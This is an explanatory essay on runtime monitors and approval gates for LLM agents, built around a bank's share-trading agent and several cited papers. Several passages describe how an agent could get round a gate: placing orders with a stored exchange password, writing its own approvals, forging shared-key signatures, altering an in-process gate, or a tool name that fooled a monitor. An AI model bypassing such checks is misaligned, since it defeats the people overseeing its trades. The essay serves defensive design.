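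The difficulty is that the machine can become very large. In the worst case, the number of states grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the formula. For ρ, which has four symbols, that would be 65,536 states instead of three. Short approval rules stay far below this limit, but a long list of rules joined into one formula can approach it.

### Rewriting the formula as events arrive

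*Progression* uses the same rewriting step but applies it only to events that happen. The monitor starts with ρ and, after each event, replaces the formula with what later events must still satisfy. In the trace without approval, the formula is still ρ after `propose` but becomes "false" after `execute`, and the monitor reports a violation. A gate would do this calculation before running the call.

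*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies progression to language models. One of its example rules forbids a system from processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. A labeller, which can be ordinary code or another language model, reads the model's inputs and outputs and identifies which events have occurred. A monitor then rewrites the formula.

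Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to compiled machines for three reasons. Progression keeps each rule separate, so the monitor can identify which one the agent broke. Someone can add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding anything. People can also read what remains of the formula, so software can put it into the prompt to remind the agent what it still has to do.

They also prove that the monitor's verdicts are correct if the labels are. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula. But the monitor may keep reporting that the case is open after satisfying the formula has become impossible, because simple rewriting may not detect a contradiction in what remains, such as F *a* ∧ G ¬*a*, which requires that *a* happen eventually and also never. Such formulas seem to be rare in practice, and the problem can't arise for ρ, because only ρ,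 "true" or "false" can remain.

In their main experiment, language model agents delivered packages, cooked meals and did school science experiments in simulated environments. The agents had to follow rules, such as delivering one package before another. One approach to finding violations had a language model read the log and the rules and decide whether the agent had broken any. The other used a language model only to label the events, and progression then checked the labels against the rules. Progression scored best, and even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. The judges did not reliably improve when the researchers gave them the correct labels for every step, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events.

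The comparison favours progression somewhat. The researchers used the same algorithm with perfect labels to determine the right answers, so their method could lose points only through labelling errors. That is a reasonable way to test whether a method applies a given formula correctly, but it can't show whether the formula expressed the intended rule. The labelling errors were not negligible, with accuracy at 77 to 79 per cent in the delivery task, 87 to 99 per cent in the cooking task and 98 to 99 per cent in the science task. The bank has an easier job because `execute_order` is a named call and the approval comes from its own system, so ordinary code can label both.

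Another test used artificial logs of coloured shapes and animals. The models had to say whether one event was eventually followed by another, with 1 to 1,000 steps in between. Smaller models started to fail at about ten steps, and their answers became nearly random. The strongest models handled this simple pattern, but with a more complicated pattern they also got worse as the distance grew. Today's models may do better than the ones in these tests, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Still, a table lookup can check whether an approval came first, so there is little reason to ask a language model.

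Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their monitor sampled possible continuations and estimated the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it picked the best of five outputs, reminded the model of the rule, or took the next output from a copy of the model whose prompt mentioned only the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these measures reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. These measures did not eliminate violations, so for trades they can at most reduce how often the gate has to block one.

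Winkler, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues compared progression with compiled machines. For one test set, they joined many rules from real business processes into long formulas and checked them against recorded traces, with a limit of 180 seconds per case. Compiled machines finished 2,621 of the 3,637 cases, and progression finished 3,535. The machines usually failed because the software ran out of time building them. Where both methods succeeded, the compiled machines were about twice as fast. A combined method, which starts with progression and switches to the machine once it is ready, finished 3,577.

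Compiling makes sense for a rule as short as the bank's, because the bank builds the machine once and can inspect every state before the agent goes live. Progression is better suited to long or changing sets of rules. *VIGIL* (2026) instead turns each decision into a query for a logic solver, which can also identify the call that broke the rule.

### One machine for each order

A trading agent may have twenty orders open at once. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a simple monitor that stores approval as a single yes-or-no value. A trusted input approves the next "send" call, whatever its contents, and that call uses up the approval. If the bank used this monitor, the desk head might approve order 17, for 500 shares, and the agent could use that approval to send order 18, for 5,000.

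The bank can instead attach the order number to every event and keep a separate machine for each number:

```
propose(17)   propose(18)   approve(17)   execute(18)   execute(17)

REFUSED       runs
```

When `execute(18)` arrives, machine 18 is still in "awaiting decision", regardless of machine 17's state. All the machines use the same transition table, so the gate only has to store a list of order numbers and their current states. With five possible states per order, not counting "violated", a single machine for twenty orders would need a state for each of the 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. No single finite machine could cover every order, because there is no limit on how many the agent may place.

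Some rule languages have a built-in way to link related calls. In *Sapien* (2026), a rule describes the permitted sequences of calls, and a call may run only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. A rule can store a value from one call, such as an order number, and compare it with values in later calls. An operator called "shuffle" lets several sequences interleave, so the agent can start order 18 before finishing order 17. *MENTOR* similarly ties events to their arguments, so a rule can link a booking to a distance check for the same route.

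### Several rules at once

The bank may also want to forbid all executions while trading in a share is suspended. A second machine can enforce this with two main states, "running" and "halted". The `halt` event moves it from "running" to "halted", and `resume` moves it back. An `execute` event in "halted" moves it to "violated". The machine ignores events that are irrelevant to this rule.

The *product* of two machines is a machine that follows both rules together. Its states are pairs, and each event moves both parts:

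```
δ((a, b), e)  =  (δ₁(a, e), δ₂(b, e))
```

The product of the order machine and the suspension machine accepts a trace only if both machines accept it. Without the "violated" states, there are 5 × 2 = 10 pairs of states. In the pair (approved, halted), the gate blocks `execute`. After `resume`, the pair is (approved, running), and the order can go out on its existing approval.

A gate can get the same result without building the product by running both machines side by side and allowing a call only if neither would move to "violated". It must check both machines before changing the state of either. Otherwise the order machine might move to "executed" while the suspension machine blocks the trade, using up the approval without a purchase. Running the machines separately also saves space, because ten rules with five states each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, while the gate stores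 only ten current states. The gate can also report which rule blocked the call.

The product is more useful before the agent goes live, because it can reveal conflicting rules. Suppose the compliance department requires a check between approval and execution, while the trading desk requires execution immediately after approval so that the price cannot move. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the product contains no path to a completed trade. A program can find this conflict by searching the states. Without that search, the bank would discover the conflict only after launch, when the agent's orders failed to go out.

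### Two approvals out of four

For very large orders, the bank might require approval from any two of four managers, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev. It is not enough for the machine to count approvals, because Ana could then approve twice. The machine has to record who approved first, so "awaiting decision" becomes five states:

| State | Ana approves | Ben approves | Cleo approves | Dev approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
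| no approval yet | Ana approved | Ben approved | Cleo approved | Dev approved |
| Ana approved | no change | approved | approved | approved |
| Ben approved | approved | no change | approved | approved |
| Cleo approved | approved | approved | no change | approved |
| Dev approved | approved | approved | approved | no change |

With "none", "approved", "executed" and "closed", this makes nine states instead of five, plus "violated". The general `approve` event also becomes four events, one for each manager. If the bank requires *k* approvals from *n* people, the machine needs one waiting state for every group of fewer than *k* people who may have approved so far:

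```
C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k − 1)
```

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Two out of four gives 1 + 4 = 5, and three out of ten gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

The bank can avoid this growth by keeping the list of approvers in separate code, which sends the machine an event only when somebody new approves. The machine then needs to count only to two. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses a similar method for numbers. Code outside the machine keeps a running total, such as the day's purchases, and passes on only whether the total exceeds the limit. The drawback is that the bank can no longer check the rule by reading the table alone. If the outside code treats "Ana" and "ana@bank.example" as two people, one manager can approve a large order twice.

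## Which violations can such rules block, and which can they only report?

A gate can block a violation only if the last step of the violation is a call that the gate can refuse. Blocking means stopping a call before it takes effect, and reporting means recording a violation that has already happened. If an approval is missing, too old or already used, the agent breaks the rule by calling `execute_order`, so a gate can block the violation by refusing the call. But if the desk head has to review each trade within a minute after it goes out, the rule is broken when the minute passes without a review, and a program can only report the violation.

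### Eight violations and what the monitor has to remember

Each trace in this table is the shortest one that has the named violation and no other. The number identifies the order, and the approver's name or role appears only where it matters.

| Violation | Shortest trace | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Missing approval | `propose(17) execute(17)` | Whether order 17 has an approval |
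| Wrong order of events | `approve(17) propose(17) execute(17)` | Whether the proposal came before the approval |
| Approval by the wrong role | `propose(17) approve(17, trainee) execute(17)` | Whether someone with the right role has approved |
| Approval by the requester | `task(Ana) propose(17) approve(17, Ana) execute(17)` | Who gave the agent its task |
| Expired approval, with a limit of 60 minutes | `propose(17) approve(17)`, then 61 minutes, then `execute(17)` | When the approval arrived |
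| Reused approval | `propose(17) approve(17) execute(17) execute(17)` | Whether a trade has used up the approval |
| Skipped check, where the bank also requires `compliance_check` | `propose(17) approve(17) execute(17)` | Which required checks have succeeded |
| Too many calls, with a limit of three trades in six hours | `propose`, `approve` and `execute` for each of four orders within six hours | The times of the last three trades |

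The table has no row for late approvals because a gate cannot distinguish a late approval from a missing one. When the agent calls `execute_order`, neither trace contains an approval yet. A monitor that reads the log in the evening can distinguish the two cases, which may matter to an auditor, since a desk head who approves late has at least looked at the trade. The table also omits orders that change after approval, because catching them depends on how the approval record describes the order.

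Skipped checks are common outside finance too. In Kamath and colleagues' opening example, the checker rejects a tool call because the agent has not called the authentication tool first. How much memory such a rule needs depends on whether the checks have a fixed order. For five checks in a fixed order, the rule needs six states, one for each number of completed checks from zero to five. If the agent may do the checks in any order, the rule needs 32 states, one for each possible set of completed checks.

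The effect of a frequency limit depends on how the bank defines the period. A limit per calendar day needs only the date and a count, but it lets the agent make three trades just before midnight and three more just after. A sliding window of six hours prevents this but requires storing trade times. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a daily limit on the total that an assistant may transfer to each recipient, and has a trusted clock attach the date to every transfer. If the agent supplied the date, it could start a new "day" whenever it reached the limit.

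A monitor can apply these rules only if the trace records the events and times they refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote rules with time windows, such as consent within the last 24 hours, and ran monitors over traces that come with public tests of agents. The traces rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. A monitor can't check whether consent has expired without timestamps, and a rule that requires approval before a risky action flags every risky action in a trace that records no approvals.

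An event's name can also mislead a monitor. In one recorded attack, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion`, and then deleted something. The monitor counted the confirmation as an approval and raised no alarm. But the recording lists `confirm_for_deletion` as a tool call, like the deletion, so it may not be evidence that a human approved anything. The share agent's gate avoids this by accepting `approve` events only from the bank's approval system.

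All eight traces in the table end with `execute`, which the gate can refuse. Plenty of reasonable rules are not like that.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about traces by whether a violation always shows in a finite trace. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give definitions that cover both finite and infinite traces. For a rule *P*:

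```
Safety:    if a trace breaks P, it has a finite prefix
           such that every extension of that prefix breaks P

Liveness:  every finite trace has an extension that satisfies P
```

A *prefix* is a beginning of a trace, and an *extension* adds zero or more events to the end of a prefix. "Approve before execute" is a *safety property* because once a trace contains an unapproved trade, no later event, including an approval, can repair it.

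"Every trade is eventually followed by a confirmation to the client" is a *liveness property*. No finite trace can show whether this one holds. If the agent bought the shares three weeks ago and has sent nothing since, it could still send the confirmation tomorrow.

Some rules combine the two, such as the "until" formula that turned out slightly wrong for the bank. Its ban on trades before the approval is a safety property, and its demand that an approval come is a liveness property:

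```
¬execute U approve   =   (approve R ¬execute)  ∧  F approve
                              safety              liveness
```

A gate can enforce the part on the left. If the desk head never approves anything, that violates the part on the right, but there is no tool call the gate could refuse to prevent it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a system that distinguishes these cases with four verdicts during a run. A rule can be permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now or violated for now. After a refund that still needs a confirmation, the verdict is "violated for now", and the agent can continue. At the end of the session, the system lists the open obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them. It then counts any that remain open as violations.

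This requires the session to end. A customer service conversation does, but an agent that trades all year has no natural endpoint, so the bank has to choose a cutoff. If it requires confirmation by 6 p.m., the rule becomes a safety property, because a trace that reaches 6 p.m. without a confirmation has permanently violated it. The deadline makes the violation detectable, but the gate still cannot prevent it.

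### What a monitor can do by halting the agent

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is stop the system when the next step would break the rule. The proof relies on the monitor having access only to the current run so far, not to its future or to other possible runs.

An enforceable rule cannot allow later events to repair a violation. Suppose a run breaks the rule until some later event occurs, as when a trade still needs its confirmation. The monitor can't rely on that event, because the system might stop first and leave the finished run in violation. It therefore has to reject the run immediately, which prevents any continuation that would have repaired the violation. The monitor must also reject each bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never stop the run. Together, these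 conditions define a safety property.

In Schneider's example, a seller takes a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do next except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies a similar rule to agents. After a certain event, the next action must be a particular tool call, and the monitor refuses everything else. For the bank, such a rule could block all other actions after a trade until the agent has sent the confirmation. This strongly pushes an agent that keeps trying to finish its task to send the confirmation, but an agent that crashes after the trade still leaves the client uninformed.

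Researchers usually require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it does not interfere with runs that would obey the rule anyway. The transparency requirement excludes monitors that enforce the confirmation rule by refusing all trades. Such a monitor is sound, since without trades no confirmation can be missing, but it is not transparent because it also blocks confirmed trades.

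With both demands in place, the argument against liveness rules fits in a few lines. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, give it for chains of filters that inspect web traffic. With the bank's events, it runs as follows:

```
Rule: every trade has a later confirmation.

If the gate passes  execute   and the run ends there,  → it is not sound.
If the gate refuses execute   and the agent would have
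                              confirmed it afterwards, → it is not transparent.
```

When the agent makes the call, the gate will risk one of these errors whether it blocks the call or allows it. A more intelligent gate would have the same problem, because it could only predict whether the agent will confirm later, and even a good prediction can be wrong.

Unlike Schneider's monitor, the agent's gate refuses a single call and lets the agent continue. Schneider considered this case too and concluded that letting a monitor choose between notifying and halting does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Ray similarly finds that, for agents' tools, a gate that decides before an irreversible call runs can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, except for rules that nothing could satisfy. Letting the gate replace a dangerous call with a harmless one adds no enforceable rules,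 though it may let the agent get more work done.

### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

Ligatti and colleagues describe an *edit automaton*, a machine that can *suppress* an action before it reaches the outside world or *insert* one that the program did not request. For each state and incoming action, its transition function gives a new state and either one action to send out or nothing. To let an action through, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original.

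Combined, these powers let a monitor hold back a series of actions until the series is complete. Take the confirmation rule again:

```
Agent's call         What the monitor sends out
execute(17)          nothing, but it reports success to the agent
research_share       nothing, but it reports success to the agent
confirm(17)          execute(17), research_share, confirm(17)
```

If the confirmation never comes, the exchange never receives the order. The monitor's output always satisfies the rule, and any run that already satisfies it comes out unchanged but later. The monitor therefore enforces a liveness property, which Schneider's kind of monitor cannot do. Databases have long done something similar by making a group of changes visible only when all of them are ready.

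The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a rule, an infinite trace is permissible exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The monitor can then wait for the next permissible prefix and release everything up to that point. Every safety property belongs to this class, along with some liveness properties. But the confirmation rule fits only if trades do not overlap forever:

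```
execute(1) execute(2) confirm(1) execute(3) confirm(2) execute(4) confirm(3) …
```

Here every trade is eventually confirmed, but after the first event at least one trade is always awaiting confirmation. A monitor that preserves the order of events could therefore never release any of them, so every trade would wait forever.

For a trading agent, though, the main obstacle is that the monitor has to simulate the result of `execute_order`. The confirmation should state the price the client paid, which isn't known until the exchange has filled the order. Ligatti and colleagues give the similar example of email, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. They also point out that some actions have a different effect if delayed, as a market order does when the price has moved. Ray uses payment followed by confirmation to show the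 difference between the two kinds of monitor. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment back, but a gate that must decide immediately whether to let an irreversible payment through cannot enforce it.

Holding actions back is more useful inside the bank's own systems. If the agent has to update a client's file in four places, a monitor can collect the changes and write them together, because nobody outside depends on the intermediate results.

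Insertion can also be used more directly, to request approval. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an edit automaton for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The automaton suppresses calls that exceed a rate limit. It also inserts a request for the user's confirmation before high-risk operations, even if the agent tries to approve them itself. The share agent's gate could likewise send order 17 to the desk head when the agent fails to propose it.

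The gate can insert a request for approval, but like any monitor, it cannot make a person approve. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that a monitor cannot insert because it lacks a secret key, and a well-designed approval is one of these. If the desk head signs approvals with a key that nobody else holds, the gate cannot produce one. The bank would want this limit, since a gate that could generate approvals would satisfy the approval rule without involving a person.

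### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider had already noticed that halting monitors, which enforce only safety properties, cannot enforce all of them. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A finite trace can show a violation, but stopping the program doesn't prevent it, because time continues. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it takes one step too many.

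Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this into a general theory by dividing events into two kinds. A monitor can prevent a *controllable* event, while an *only observable* event happens whatever the monitor does. Their standard example of the latter is the tick of a clock. For the share agent, the division looks like this:

| Controllable by the gate | Only observable |
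|---|---|
| `propose`, `execute`, `confirm` and the agent's other tool calls | Clock ticks, and therefore `expire` |
| | `approve` and `reject` from the bank's approval system |
| | A trading halt or a failure at the exchange |

Basin and colleagues compare two rules that look alike. After a failed login, there must be no new login for at least three time units. After a request, there must be a delivery within three time units. Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the login rule, because it observes the failure and then refuses logins until enough ticks have passed. The delivery rule fails for a simple reason:

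```
request tick tick tick         still permissible, since a delivery may come now
request tick tick tick tick    violation
```

The monitor has to accept the upper trace. The next event is a tick, which the monitor can't prevent, and that produces the lower trace, which it should have rejected.

Under their theorem, a rule is enforceable if and only if every violation becomes irreparable at a controllable event, a program can decide whether a finite trace can still lead to a permissible run, and the empty trace obeys the rule. The last requirement excludes rules that the agent would have broken before doing anything.

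For a small machine, anyone can check the condition on controllable events by reading the transition table. In the order machine, which has five ordinary states, only the `execute` column leads from an ordinary state to "violated". Since `execute` is the agent's own call, the gate can prevent every violation, and "approve before execute" is enforceable.

Suppose the desk head wants fast trading and proposes a different rule, under which the agent may trade at once but a person must approve the trade within 60 seconds. The trace breaks this rule once 60 seconds pass without an approval. By then the bank already owns the shares, so the gate can only record the violation and alert someone. Refusing such calls at the start would prevent the violation, but it would also block trades that the desk head would have approved in time.

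The bank can get around this by holding the call. The gate keeps the order for up to 60 seconds, sends it to the exchange if the approval arrives, and discards it otherwise. This works because it changes the rule back to "approve before execute", now with a deadline for the desk head. However, each order must then wait for its approval, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

If trades must go out immediately, the gate can still limit the damage by refusing the next one. The gate can enforce a rule such as "no new trade while an earlier one has gone more than 60 seconds without approval", which has the same form as the login rule. This rule can't block the trade that went unapproved, but if the bank also limits the agent to three trades in six hours, at most three trades can go out before the gate refuses the rest. A stricter version has no time limit and requires the desk head to approve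 each trade before the agent can make another.

The bank may also want the desk head to decide on every proposal within ten minutes. Here too, the violation occurs when time runs out, so the gate can only report it. But the gate does control what happens to the waiting order. Discarding it is usually the cautious choice for a purchase but may not be for a sale in a falling market, so the bank has to choose a default for each type of order in advance.

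| Rule | What completes the violation | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before execute | The agent's `execute` | Block |
| At most three trades in six hours | The agent's fourth `execute` | Block |
| No trade within three minutes after a failure at the exchange | The agent's `execute` | Block |
| Approve within 60 seconds after execution | The clock | Report, or hold the call and so change the rule |
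| Decide on each proposal within ten minutes | The clock | Report |
| Confirm each trade to the client eventually | Nothing in any finite trace | Report at a cutoff that the bank chooses |

A program can sort rules in this way before the agent goes live. Basin and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as a finite-state machine or in a temporal logic with time limits. The check can be slow for large rules. For finite-state machines, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, and for the logic with time limits it is harder still. A bank's approval rules are small enough that this should rarely matter.

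### Why a finite machine cannot count without limit

So far, each approval has belonged to one numbered order. Suppose the desk head instead issues interchangeable approvals, each good for one purchase of 100 ACME shares at the market price. She can issue several in the morning, and the agent uses them when the price is right. The rule is that at every point in the trace, there must be no more executions than approvals.

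No finite-state machine can enforce this rule if there is no limit on the number of approvals. Suppose that a machine with *n* states could. Feed it each of these *n* + 1 traces, starting from its initial state:

```
no approvals,   approve,   approve approve,   …,   approve repeated n times
```

There are more traces than states, so two different numbers of approvals, *i* and *j* with *i* < *j*, must lead to the same state. Suppose the agent then attempts *i* + 1 trades. After *i* approvals, the machine must block the last trade, but after *j* approvals it must allow them all, because *j* is at least *i* + 1. Since the machine starts from the same state and reads the same events in both cases, it must make the same decisions. It therefore either lets an unapproved trade through or blocks an approved one.

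With *n* = 3, for example, the machine might treat three approvals the same as two. If it blocks a third trade, the agent can't use one of the desk head's approvals. If it allows a third trade, the agent can also make one on days when she approved only two.

A limit on unused approvals solves the problem. Let the bank allow at most *K* of them at a time and ignore any further approval until the agent has used one. The machine's state is then the number of unused approvals, *k*:

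```
approve:   k → k + 1   if k < K;     K → K
execute:   k → k − 1   if k > 0;     REFUSED if k = 0
```

This machine has *K* + 1 states, numbered 0 to *K*, and no smaller machine would work. With *K* states or fewer, two of the *K* + 1 possible numbers of unused approvals would share a state, and after enough executions the machine would wrongly allow or block one in one of the two cases. A machine that checks logs also needs a "violated" state, for a total of *K* + 2. For *K* = 3, the gate needs four states. For *K* = 65,535, it needs 65,536, exactly the number that two bytes of memory can represent.

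The limit is also good policy because if sixty approvals pile up, the agent can buy 6,000 shares within seconds, long after the desk head has forgotten giving most of those approvals.

Numbering the orders avoids this kind of counting, but the gate's storage still grows with the number of orders. Schneider expected finite storage to be enough in practice because real security rules seem to need little of it, and he was probably right about approval rules. A few other rules need more storage. Basin and colleagues describe one that requires a system to undo its recent actions in reverse order after a failure. No finite-state machine can enforce this rule for runs of unlimited length, because it would have to remember the entire sequence of actions. With two kinds of action and at most ten actions to undo, the machine already has to distinguish 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 sequences.

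The machine could have a counter with no limit, and ordinary software often uses something close to one. The difficulty then lies in analysing the rule rather than running it. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and test for zero, no program can always determine whether a given rule forbids anything. A bank could then have a rule that never blocks a call, and no general tool would be guaranteed to detect it.

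A rule with counters can still be analyzed if the counters only go up and the rule compares each one with a fixed number, as a daily limit per recipient does. The rule "executions must not exceed approvals" doesn't meet this condition because it compares two counters. The limit *K* makes it an ordinary finite machine again, so a program can search all its states.

### Requirements that no single trace can break

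A monitor reads one trace at a time, and some requirements concern several traces together. Suppose the bank advises a company that may make an offer for ACME, and a confidential file says whether the offer will happen. The agent can read the file. Its trades in ACME must not depend on what the file contains, because that would be insider trading. Ignoring everything else, there are four possible traces:

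| | The agent buys | The agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The file says "yes" | yes–buy | yes–wait |
| The file says "no" | no–buy | no–wait |

A hypothetical agent, Mixed, can produce all four traces with equal probability. Somebody who sees it buy learns nothing about the offer, so Mixed meets the requirement. Another agent, Leaky, produces only yes–buy and no–wait, so its trades reveal the contents of the file.

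A monitor that checks each trace separately cannot catch Leaky. It must accept all four traces, since Mixed is compliant and can produce any of them. Those four include yes–buy and no–wait, the only traces Leaky ever produces. Schneider used this kind of argument to show that execution monitors cannot enforce rules about the flow of information. Removing traces can make a compliant system break such a rule, but it can never make a system break a safety property.

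A requirement of this kind is a *hyperproperty*, a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Another example is "Clients with the same instructions and the same holdings get the same treatment", which cannot be checked by looking at each trace separately. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set *H* of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set *S* of all its possible traces is a member of *H*. An ordinary rule about traces is a special case, where *S* belongs to *H* whenever each trace in *S* individually obeys the rule. Schneider's definition of a security policy already covered hyperproperties, though the name came later.

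A monitor can check some rules that need information from several runs. If the agent runs once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the bank limits its purchases for the day, the gate can join the two logs into one trace and add up the total. It cannot check the rule about the confidential file this way, because that rule requires a comparison with a run that never took place. If the file contains "yes", the log cannot show what the agent would have done if it had contained "no", and vice versa.

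The bank can make such comparisons in testing by running the agent many times in a simulated market, changing only the contents of the file, and measuring how often it buys. It needs many runs because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. A clear difference would be evidence of a leak, but finding none would not rule out a leak in other situations.

During live trading, a gate can enforce only a substitute that is stricter than the real requirement. Checks that follow data through a run are also such substitutes. Schneider's example of a security automaton forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The equivalent rule for the share agent forbids any trade in ACME after it has opened the confidential file. This rule is a safety property that needs two states, and the gate can block every violation of it. But the rule also blocks a purchase that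 a client ordered last week, before anyone at the bank had heard of the offer.

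## How is the rule tied to the tool, and the approval to one action?

The state machines described so far work only if every call to the tool passes through the gate, the agent can't create an approval itself, and each approval identifies the exact order it covers.

### Every route to the tool

Suppose the bank puts a gate in front of `execute_order`, but the agent can also run Python code on a server that stores the password for the exchange. If the gate refuses a call, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, find the password and place the order directly. That order never passes through the gate, so the gate can't block it and its log doesn't show it.

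*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate for agents' actions and formally defines where it must be placed. The gate is in the right place if an action can affect the outside world only after the gate has permitted it. The guarantee fails on any route that avoids the gate, whatever features the gate has.

Finding every route takes work, because an agent might reach the exchange through a second software library, an old version of the tool, or another agent with its own access. Databases can also start actions by themselves when a record changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that checks for such routes in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. It labels each route by which an action could have a lasting effect as "covered", "blocked" or "unclassified", and stops the action if any route is unclassified. It repeats the check just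 before saving the result, because permissions may have changed in the meantime. When the researchers granted an extra permission between the two checks in one test, EffectMatch rejected all 20 runs, but a version without a fresh second check accepted all 20. Checking the routes raised the median time for a small database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an order that waits for a person. The researchers tested representative kinds of route and don't claim to have covered everything a database or operating system can do.

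It is safer to keep the tool's credentials away from the agent, so that it can't use the tool even through a route someone forgot to block. Fatmi suggests issuing credentials only after the gate has permitted an action, and limiting them to that action. The bank can't change how the exchange's login works, but it can keep the password inside the gate and block network connections from the agent's server to the exchange.

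The gate's location matters for the same reason. Fatmi allows it to run inside the agent's program, beside it on the same machine, as a separate server that all requests pass through, or as a hosted service. Running it inside the program is fastest but depends on the machine being secure. An agent that can run code might be able to alter a gate in its own program, so a separate server seems the better choice for trades.

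*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system that goes further by leaving all execution to the company's existing application. The model receives only a list of actions that the current user may take, and the application checks and carries out each request. In 25 trials in a working business application, the system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action. With some safety layers switched off, it completed only 17. The application's own permission checks still caught most unsafe attempts, but two changes to the wrong record went through. Both requests were well formed, and the user had permission to make the changes. The researchers were testing their own system, and 25 trials are too few to estimate how often such errors happen. But access controls didn't prevent these two, so someone also has to confirm which record the agent is about to change.

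### Who can write an approval

If the agent can write to the bank's approvals table, it can approve its own orders, and every state machine that relies on the `approve` event will let them through. Zhang and colleagues tested a related case in which the action had the right effects but the approval came from an untrusted source. EffectMatch rejected all 20 runs, while a version that didn't check the approval's source accepted all 20.

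EffectMatch checks an approval's source with a signature computed from the approval record and a secret key. Someone who alters the record without the key can't produce a matching signature. The prototype uses HMAC, a method in which the same key creates and checks signatures. This is simple and fast, but any program that can check an approval can also forge one.

The bank can avoid this with public-key signatures. The desk head's device signs approvals with a private key, and the gate holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An attacker who took over the gate could still misuse the exchange password, but couldn't forge the desk head's approval.

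### One call through Faramesh

The bank's order machine follows an order from proposal to trade. Faramesh has five states of its own, which follow a single call through the gate:

```
proposed    →  evaluating
evaluating  →  permitted     if the decision is PERMIT
evaluating  →  deferred      if the decision is DEFER
evaluating  →  denied        if the decision is DENY
deferred    →  evaluating    when an approval or other signal arrives
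```

Suppose the agent calls `execute_order` for order 17. In the "proposed" state, Faramesh rewrites the call in a standard form, with a fixed field order and one agreed name for each thing. In Fatmi's example, three requests to send the same email become identical text, although they differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field. Faramesh then computes a *hash* of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. If the agent later changes 500 shares to 5,000, the new hash won't match the original.

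The rewriting has to be correct, though. If it treated two classes of ACME shares as the same, approval to buy one would also apply to the other. Fatmi therefore counts this step among the parts of the system that the operator has to trust.

In "evaluating", the gate computes a decision from three inputs:

```
d = B(A, P, S)

A   the call in standard form
P   the rules in force
S   the current state: approvals, the day's purchases, trading halts, and so on
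```

The same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can repeat the calculation later. Order 17 has no approval yet, so the decision is DEFER and the call waits.

When the desk head approves the order, Faramesh adds the approval to *S* and evaluates the call again. Since the first evaluation, the exchange may have suspended trading in ACME, the client may have withdrawn cash, or the bank may have lowered its limits. If the approval released the order directly, it would override these changes, including any the desk head didn't know about. The second evaluation applies every rule to the current state, and the approval satisfies only the rule that required it.

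Each permitted call receives a signed permit containing the call's hash. The permit can also have an expiry time and be limited to one use. The tool must check the permit before it acts. If the permit has expired, the gate must evaluate the call again, and the bank can revoke an unused permit. A short gap remains between the last check and the trade. Fatmi concedes that closing it completely would mean locking everything the decision depends on, and no bank can freeze the market while it sends an order.

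### Why a missing decision counts as refusal

The gate may crash, or the approvals database may not respond. In Faramesh, a call without a valid decision record counts as denied. If a missing decision counted as permission, anyone could get an order through by overloading the gate. An ordinary fault would also release orders, just when the bank had the least information about them.

Refusing by default means that an outage also stops urgent sales. The bank can reduce this problem by giving its human traders a route the agent can't use to reach the exchange.

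Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, the gate always denied or deferred the action. None of the 10,000 direct calls without a permit ran, nor did any of the 10,000 calls that reused an old permit for a new action. When 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of the same request, the action never ran twice. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds.

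Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 99.93 per cent in normal operation, where anything below 100 per cent means that some actions ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, that is about 7 in every 10,000 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the zeros elsewhere. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced, but doesn't explain the inconsistency. The tests are decent evidence that such a gate can be fast, but weaker evidence that nobody can get around it, because the designer also chose the attacks.

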